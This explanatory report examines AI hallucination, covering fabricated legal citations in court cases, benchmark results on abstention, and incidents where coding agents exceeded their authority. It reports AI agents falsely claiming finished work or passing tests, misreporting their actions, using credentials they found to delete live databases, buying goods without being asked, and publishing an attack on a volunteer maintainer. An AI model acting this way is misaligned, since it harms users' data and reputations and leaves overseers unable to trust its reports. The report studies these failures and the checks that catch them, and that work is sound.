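Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for relevant documents and add passages from them to the text before the model answers. If the added text includes the shop's 14-day returns policy, the model is far more likely to continue with "14" than "60". Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination.

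The search can find the wrong document, though. A query about "opened headphones" might return the shop's policy on faulty goods, or last year's terms. A model also needs knowledge to search well. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announces a factual benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which commonly stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get nothing useful.

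A model can also misread the right document. Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days, except for opened audio products. An answer that leaves out the exception contradicts the page it relies on. Kalai and colleagues call errors that contradict the supplied text intrinsic hallucinations and warn that search may not help with them.

A citation to a real document can also mislead if the document does not support the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on scientific problems. The model was very good at supporting literature reviews but sometimes cited work of only shallow relevance. Someone who checks only that the cited article exists will miss this. Legal research tools that search real case law can also cite cases that do not support the claim.

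When a search finds nothing or doesn't run, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers gave models tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final message failed to disclose that. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The omission is particularly misleading because a user who knows the system has a search tool will probably assume it searched.

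### Invented reports of completed work

A coding agent's final message is also generated text. Reports of finished programming work usually say that the tests passed, so the agent may write this even if it ran no tests.

The missing-fact explanation fits these reports badly, because the agent's own record lists the commands it ran. Grading may explain more, since a test like SWE-bench gives zero both for a faulty repair and for admitting that the repair didn't work. If training also rewards reports that look complete, a model could learn to produce them whether or not it did the work. OpenAI treats such reports as a possible sign that a model puts finishing the task ahead of other considerations, including safety.

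Evidence from one strong model suggests that lack of ability is not the main reason language models invent information. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes skipped checks it could easily have run and presented guesses as facts.

Training can greatly reduce the problem. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so the comparison between the models is more informative than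 either model's rate.

Yang and colleagues found a rate of 37 percent in real sessions, but they used a broader definition, so their figure is hard to compare with the results of these tests. A firm can deal with the most common claim without waiting for better models. It can have separate software run the tests and attach the results, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

### Accuracy and willingness to abstain

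Current benchmarks measure how much a model knows separately from how often it guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), designed for Artificial Analysis, tests models this way on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves abstentions neutral. The score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many wrong answers as right ones.

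The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. It is easy to misread this as the share of all answers that are wrong.

On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and left about 9 percent unanswered or partly answered. It would then have given a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

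Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4 percent, so whatever its accuracy, it answered at most about 4 percent of all the questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's share. The shop might reasonably prefer it for unsupervised answers to customers, while a researcher who checks everything might prefer the more accurate model. If each wrong answer were penalized 9 points, Fable 5.2's answers would score about −29, although a model told of that penalty might abstain more often.

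A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8 percent. A model that declined to answer every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

### Whether newer models fabricate less

The best net scores have risen quickly:

| Snapshot | Best net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | 13 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Gemini 3 Pro |
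| 2026, before GPT-6 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| After GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Version 1.1, from October 2026 | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero. The middle rows come from earlier results that Artificial Analysis published. Version 1.1 uses a different set of questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. But the change doesn't explain the latest rise, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

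Much of the improvement comes from models having more knowledge. Top accuracy rose by 22 points between the second row and the last, which left fewer questions for which a model might invent an answer. This reduced fabrication, but it does not show that models have become better at declining to answer when they lack the information.

Newer models are sometimes worse at declining to answer when they don't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that on factual questions without search, the model abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. A single "honesty" score would hide these differences and others. The model was also less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but more willing to state something it knew to be false when a deployer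 instructed it to and the harm seemed low.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so error rates on them are far higher than in ordinary use.

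The evidence suggests that capability and training matter more for this kind of failure than the governance claim implies. Results varied greatly between models, whereas Fable 5.2 scored 67, 65 and 64 at its three highest effort settings, which a customer can choose between. But a closed-book test excludes most of what a deployer controls. A shop, for example, decides whether its chatbot can see the returns policy, whether it may say that it doesn't know an answer, and whether an employee is available when it says so.

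## Invented information in courts, reports and customer service

Courts provide the best public record of deployed AI systems inventing information, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every source a lawyer cites and judges publish their decisions. People who read a consultant's report or ask a chatbot about a refund seldom have the same reason or means to check.

### Mata v. Avianca

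The first widely known case began when a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. His lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find, because ChatGPT had made them up. When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT for them and filed the text it produced.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" According to the legal data company Vaquill AI, Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and making false statements to the court. Their conduct after the brief was challenged mattered as well as the brief itself.

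### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected such decisions since April 2025. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He usually leaves out mere allegations, though he makes some exceptions. The total has grown quickly:

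| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| Early April 2026 | More than 1,200 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) gives the April figure, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the latest one.

Quarterly figures are more informative than a running total, which can only go up. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200.

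Some of that fall will probably disappear next year as Charlotin finds more cases from the autumn. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but he counted only 117 cases for the whole period since 1 October, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. Decisions also come months after the filings they discuss, so a ruling from this summer may concern a model from last year.

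### Use, detection and error

The count depends on how many filings people write with AI, what share of those contain invented material, and what share of the inventions a court notices and Charlotin finds. If use doubled, the error rate halved and the share detected rose by half, the count would rise by 50 percent even though AI-assisted filings had become more reliable.

AI use in court filings has certainly grown, although nobody can say exactly how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's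 accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent.

*Pro Se Automation* found that people without lawyers brought 16.8 percent of non-prisoner federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, up from a historical level of about 11 percent. AI is a plausible explanation because chatbots make it much easier to write a complaint without a lawyer, but the filing statistics don't show who used one.

Detection has probably improved too. Lawyers can now earn money by exposing an opponent's invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. Some judges also criticise lawyers who miss an opponent's fakes, according to an ABA Journal story quoted by Currier (2026). The database still relies heavily on one person, Charlotin, who told Bloomberg that maintaining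 it was starting to feel like too much.

If use and detection are rising while the number of decisions falls, the error rate per filing has probably fallen. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. This is evidence that capability matters, since a lawyer's duty to read the cases has not changed since 2023. Heavier penalties may also have persuaded more lawyers to read them, and the database can't separate the two effects.

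Charlotin doesn't consider the problem a major one, and the recorded cases are few. *Pro Se Automation* covers about 4.6 million federal civil cases over 22 fiscal years, or roughly 210,000 a year. In October 2026 the database had 1,492 American entries. Even if all of them had come from a single year of those federal cases, they would make up only 0.7 percent of that year's total, though nobody knows how many fabrications went unnoticed.

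Other collections give different totals because they count different things. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October by including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, counting undisclosed AI use as well as invented law.

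### Kinds of error and who makes them

Charlotin sorts the errors into a few kinds. A filing may cite a case or statute that doesn't exist, invent a quotation, or misdescribe a real decision. A smaller number of filings rely on overturned or repealed law.

Many filings contain several kinds of error at once. Of 50 consecutive entries for decisions dated 4 to 18 November 2025, 41 involved something that did not exist, usually a case. In 31, the filing contained a false quotation or misdescribed a source, and nine of those 31 filings cited only real sources. The mix may have changed since then. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

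Some entries may not involve AI. In one of the 50, *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the judge first rejected the insurer's explanation that typing mistakes and poor eyesight had produced the wrong citations, but the court later accepted a technical audit that traced the errors to a human source.

Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI counted 885 of these in October 2026, and 587 that involved a lawyer. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. A few entries concern expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. For example, a German court reduced an expert's fee to zero because of invented material.

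The database lists the tool responsible as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries for lawyers. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers.

### How far an invention can travel

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi discovered that both sides had cited nonexistent cases. A Louisiana lawyer was suing the city over legal fees. The city's two filings cited four invented cases between them, and the lawyer's reply cited two. Neither side noticed the other's fake cases until the judge tried to look them up.

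Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings with an AI tool and a local lawyer who signed them without checking the citations. The city's lead lawyer, a partner at her firm, ignored its written policy requiring lawyers to verify the tool's output. The judge also found that she knew the tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law. The other side's lead lawyer said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, the lawyer filed more invented law in a bankruptcy court.

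In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers, barred the two lead lawyers from her district's courts for two years and imposed fines of $1,000 to $3,500. She had already cancelled the March trial, and the clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers. *Withers* shows that a rule that people must check may achieve nothing if a filing can go out without anyone confirming that they did.

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, involved a tool made specifically for legal work. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing a client's sentence for drug trafficking. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, he had a staff member upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel and generate first drafts, which he did not check properly. The principal brief misquoted and misdescribed precedent. According to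 The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026), the judges grew suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The court replaced the lawyer, refused to pay him and restarted the briefing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*. His client, who may have known nothing about the drafting process, had to wait longer for an appeal because of it.

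*AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England also cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search. Search engine users may now receive AI-written answers without choosing to use a chatbot.

Invented information does the most damage when a judge adopts it. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court took bogus citations from an order that one side's lawyer had drafted for it. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order after finding that a judge had used two false quotations from case law. Readers have good reason to trust a court's order, so invented information in one could easily spread to other cases.

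Corrections can also fail. A corrected brief from lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, contained more fake cases (Masnick, 2026). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

### Tests of legal research tools

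Unlike court records, tests can measure an error rate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. Some were ordinary research questions. Others depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, asked for a simple fact, or contained a false premise, such as asking about a judge's dissent in a case where the judge did not dissent.

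The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17 percent of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33 percent, and GPT-4 in 43 percent. Retrieval helped, but much less than some advertising implied. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin later compared vendors' old and new marketing and found that most had overclaimed and then backtracked, at least implicitly.

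UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the 17 to 33 percent range in the present tense, but the tests date from 2024, and vendors have since changed the products tested. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult, so a lawyer with a routine question would probably have seen fewer errors even in 2024.

In a newer test, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, had models write whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These faults are serious, but most aren't fabrications. The two tests measured different things, so they can't show how far the error rate has fallen since 2024.

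### Consultants' reports and medical notes

No opposing lawyer checks a report written for a government or a company. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for reviewing the government's system for penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o.

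The government department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. The city's lead lawyer in *Withers* had similarly argued that the law in her briefs was correct even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit for what another court had called a "stroke of pure luck". The same objection applies to the report, because readers use its references to judge whether its recommendations rest on evidence.

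Expertise in AI does not prevent these errors. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, Hale (June 2026) reported that the consultancy's publication was full of hallucinations. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a book about AI and truth that contained invented or misattributed quotations, and a reporter covering AI who lost his job for publishing invented quotations in a story about a rogue agent. It also cites a study of service workers who failed to check AI output, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

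Invented medical notes are harder to detect than invented references. If an AI scribe adds a symptom to a patient's record, there is no library catalogue to check it against, and the doctor may not remember the conversation well enough to notice. When a scribe recorded that a patient, Rebecca Green, used psychedelic mushrooms, she knew it was false, but many patients never read their notes.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured this kind of error by comparing recordings with transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. The recordings were not of medical appointments, and the model is now old. More recently, government evaluators in Ontario found serious errors in transcripts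 from 20 programs intended for doctors, according to a Canadian Broadcasting report reposted on home.social's *#aierrors* page. Some of those errors were omissions and mistakes rather than inventions. The evaluators found them by testing the programs on conversations during a purchasing process, and any hospital could run similar tests before it signs a contract.

### False statements from the company itself

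In the court cases, a lawyer passed on information that an AI tool had invented. A customer service chatbot gives answers on behalf of the company that runs it, and the customer often has no other source of information.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While booking flights, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the airline did not give refunds for travel that had already taken place, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with this policy on the airline's website. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

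The tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024 as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It had been careless in making the statement.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance had cost money.

The duty came from the relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

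The tribunal also rejected the airline's defence that it had provided a link to the correct page, because it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another or know which part to trust. It accepted that Moffatt would not have bought such expensive tickets at the last minute without the promise, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, so the answer may have come from a badly written script. The tribunal's reasoning would be the same either way, because it concerned the airline's care over its own statements, not the technology.

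When Cursor's support agent invented a single-device policy in April 2025, customers had no correct page to check it against. The agent signed its emails "Sam", so they also had little reason to suspect a machine. Some cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder publicly denied that the policy existed. The company said it would label AI-written support emails in future, which would alert customers to possible errors without showing them which answers were false.

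### What citation checks catch and miss

A citation check can mean several different things, and each catches errors that the one before it misses:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | Nonexistent cases, as in *Withers* | False quotations from real cases, as in *Farris* |
| Search the decision for the quoted words | False quotations | Genuine quotations that don't support the point |
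| Read the decision | Misdescribed rulings | Later rulings that overturned it |
| Use a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Overturned decisions | Strong arguments that the brief leaves out |

Software can do a first check of citations almost instantly. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation whose free tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. A flagged citation may still be real, because the collection is incomplete. The organisation is still adding filings from state courts, which handle most American cases. But the flags give lawyers a short list to investigate, and a firm could refuse to file a document until someone has cleared every flagged citation in it.

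Looking up the citations would have missed every error in nine of the 50 November 2025 entries and some of the errors in another 22. The errors that this check misses will make up a larger share of the total as models get better at citing real cases. They also take the longest to find, because someone has to read the decision and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

None of these checks works on a claim without a citation, and a chatbot's answer about refunds usually has none. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted their fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called it a coverup, and the fines and costs eventually exceeded $110,000.

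## How AI agents come to act beyond their authority

An AI agent sends commands, payments and messages itself, so its mistakes can take effect without a person acting on them. An invented court case, by contrast, does harm only when a lawyer files it or a judge relies on it.

### The agent's loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. In the case of the developer who asks a coding agent to repair a broken test setup, it goes like this:

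1. The software around the model gives it the developer's request, any standing rules and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands.
2. The model writes a plan and then a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it.
3. The software runs the call. If the call goes to another service, such as a database, it carries a credential, meaning a password or an access token.
4. The service checks the credential and performs the operation if the credential covers it.
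5. The software adds the result to the text so far, and the model writes its next step.

The cycle ends when the model writes a final message instead of another tool call. After an access error, the cycle can continue, because the error is added to the text the model works from. The model may then look for a different password.

The database receives only the credential, not the developer's request. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-based credentials for agents, lists four weaknesses found in past incidents, one of which is that a service can't tell an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential the agent is using.

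### Authorised, permitted and attempted actions

An AI agent overreaches when it tries an action outside its authority. The overreach takes effect only if the agent's permissions allow that action. The agent's exposure is the set of actions that its permissions allow but its authority does not cover.

Suppose the coding agent has a password that works for both the test database and the live one:

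| Action | Authorised? | Permitted? | Attempted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the test database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary work |
| Delete the live database | No | Yes | Yes | Overreach that takes effect |
| Copy the live customer records | No | Yes | No | Exposure only |
| Open the payroll system | No | No | Yes | Overreach that fails |
| Restart the test server | Yes | No | Yes | An access error during legitimate work |

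Swapping the password for one that works only on the test database would change *P* and leave *T* alone. But if *P* is too narrow, the agent may be unable to restart the test server and finish its job. An access error of that kind led the developer's agent to look for a password.

An agent can be able to exceed its authority for months without doing so. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' approval prompts to save time, in working environments that held credentials for live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems while debugging. In both cases the developer had just created the table as scratch space and planned to rebuild it, so the agents had stayed within their authority and the firm lost nothing. But nothing in the setup distinguished a scratch table from a critical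 one. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a security company and don't name the developers' firm, so the example illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common such setups are.

The boundary of *A* is often unclear. Salomon and colleagues propose determining it from the user's instructions, work tickets and company policy. They acknowledge that this evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave its status unknown, and they recommend reviewing the unknown cases rather than counting them all as violations.

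The limits of *P* can also be hard to identify, because an agent's permissions include every credential it can reach, not only the ones it was given. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) distinguishes finding a credential from using it. In one of its examples, an agent can't open a request to merge code because the user's token no longer works. The agent searches several places where the computer stores credentials, then reports the problem and tells the user how to fix it, which the paper does not consider overreach. In a constructed example, the agent finds a colleague's token marked "do not share" and uses it to complete the task, which the paper rates as severe overreach.

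### An unrequested purchase

News reports of overreach often leave out the facts needed to place an action in these sets, and some are wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reports of agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 of the records, and the sources contradicted two others. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. In the six cases that follow, it therefore matters whether a claim comes from the user, the company or a record of the commands.

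The simplest kind of overreach is taking a step beyond the task. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, but it bought some through Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and charged them to his card, "all on its own", in his words. An agent comparing prices on a shopping site is already on the pages where customers place orders, so it needed only a few more clicks to buy the eggs.

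The charge is good evidence of what Operator did, and the journalist's account is the evidence of what he meant to allow. Neither shows why the model went from searching to buying, and Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon report no explanation from OpenAI.

### A freeze that existed only in writing

During a code freeze in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a company called SaaStr. SaaStr's founder had told the agent many times to make no changes without permission.

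Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, so the founder's, the company's and the agent's accounts of it match. The agent's account is the weakest evidence of the three because the agent had also misreported its actions.

The agent broke a rule it had received many times, and the report blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested that explanation by building an offline copy of the situation, with a code freeze, a bug to fix in a demonstration app, and software tests that used the live database. They also built a control version that differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

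The experiment suggests that an agent can break a freeze by accident. Running tests is a routine part of fixing a bug, and a model that doesn't connect the tests with the live data has no reason to apply the freeze to them. The researchers had no access to Replit's logs, so they showed that a shared database is enough to produce this loss, not that the SaaStr deletion happened this way.

### A token for domain names

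The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, has the best public record of the six cases because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published the command. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane writes that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch in the staging environment on 24 April 2026 and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live data.

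Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he writes that he would never have stored it if he had known what else it could do.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account. The deletion request carried a valid token, so Railway's system handled it as it would a request from a routine script. A deletion made through the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, but one sent this way took effect immediately.

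The two accounts conflict over Railway's tokens and over the recovery of the data. Crane says that the tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave far more access than the work required. A day after the deletion, Crane wrote that he had restored his service from a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), published in August, still describes the backups as unrecoverable in what is evidently the same incident.

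Other writers disagree about the credential. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the developer gave the model access to the live system. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token that belonged to PocketOS and that the agent found for itself. The difference matters because giving an agent access to live data is a decision about its authority, even if it is a bad one. Nobody at PocketOS had made that decision, and the token enlarged *P* without anyone noticing.

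When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, then listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation fits the command the agent ran, but a model can give a convincing explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. The command is therefore better evidence of what went wrong than the agent's own account.

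Exposed credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets, such as passwords and tokens, in public code on GitHub in 2025. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside tools. More than half relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which usually keep working until somebody cancels them.

### An engineer's access

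An agent can also start with too much access because it inherits a person's permissions. In mid-December 2025, part of AWS went down in mainland China after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers would normally have required a second person's approval but did not in this case.

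Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation and attributes the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

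TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent deleted the environment. Amazon's internal review would presumably settle the question, but the public has only the employees' and the company's accounts.

The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents" and that the reference disappeared before a meeting. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

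The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Amazon says the role's permissions were too broad, so anyone using it could have caused the outage, while the employees point to the agent's choice to delete a working environment. Amazon hasn't said whether an engineer fixing the same problem would have been likely to delete it.

It is also unclear whether the agent exceeded its authority. Wang and colleagues write that it bypassed the required two-person sign-off, which makes it sound as if the agent got around a control. But according to the Financial Times, the engineers didn't ask for a second approval. If they had let the agent choose how to solve the problem, the deletion may have been a poor decision within its authority.

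### A live database treated as disposable

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news story, summarises a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer had deliberately connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. The command emptied the live database and rebuilt it from outdated instructions, which reset all 22 tables and deleted users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were missing from the rebuilt database because the old instructions didn't include them.

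The agent soon wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that the database was gone and it was to blame. Backups and other copies saved most of the content. The story relies on the developer's post and cites no statement from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The technical details are at least consistent with one another, since a tool that empties its shadow database would erase a real one if given the wrong address.

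The agent was supposed to be working in this database, so a check for unnecessary access would not have revealed the danger. The command's main purpose was harmless, but one setting caused the damage. A rule such as "never delete data" would have helped only if the model had identified the comparison as something that could delete data.

### From a code contribution to a person's reputation

In the other cases, the agent damaged something or spent money while pursuing roughly the task it had. An agent built on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, instead targeted a volunteer who maintained a software project. He had rejected the agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

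The post shows what the agent did but not what its owner had asked it to do, and whether the agent overreached depends on that request. Wang and colleagues interpret the task as contributing code, which would not have authorized the agent to do anything affecting a stranger's reputation. If the owner had told the agent to argue publicly with anyone who rejected its work, the post would have been within its authority and the owner would be to blame.

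No credential would have allowed the agent to post about software bugs but not about people, because the website doesn't distinguish between the two. For actions like this, *P* is bound to be wider than *A* unless somebody reads what the agent writes before it is published.

### Why a written rule is a weaker limit

At both SaaStr and PocketOS, the agent broke written rules it had been given. A written rule is part of the text that the model continues from. It makes some actions less likely, which changes *T* but not *P*. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". But if the agent lacks a permission, other software rejects the request whatever the model has written.

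A rule also works only if the model recognises that it applies. Crane quotes the agent as citing a ban on destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, but a person would see that the ban also covers something so much worse. The agent acknowledged this when Crane asked afterwards, but it hadn't applied the ban before deleting the volume.

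Wang, Alam and colleagues found evidence that agents' failure to recognize hazards is a large part of the problem. In the incidents they rebuilt, most of the harm still occurred when the rule was restated. Adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would wipe the live database, reduced harm for all five models. If the models had simply been disregarding their instructions, the more specific wording should have made much less difference.

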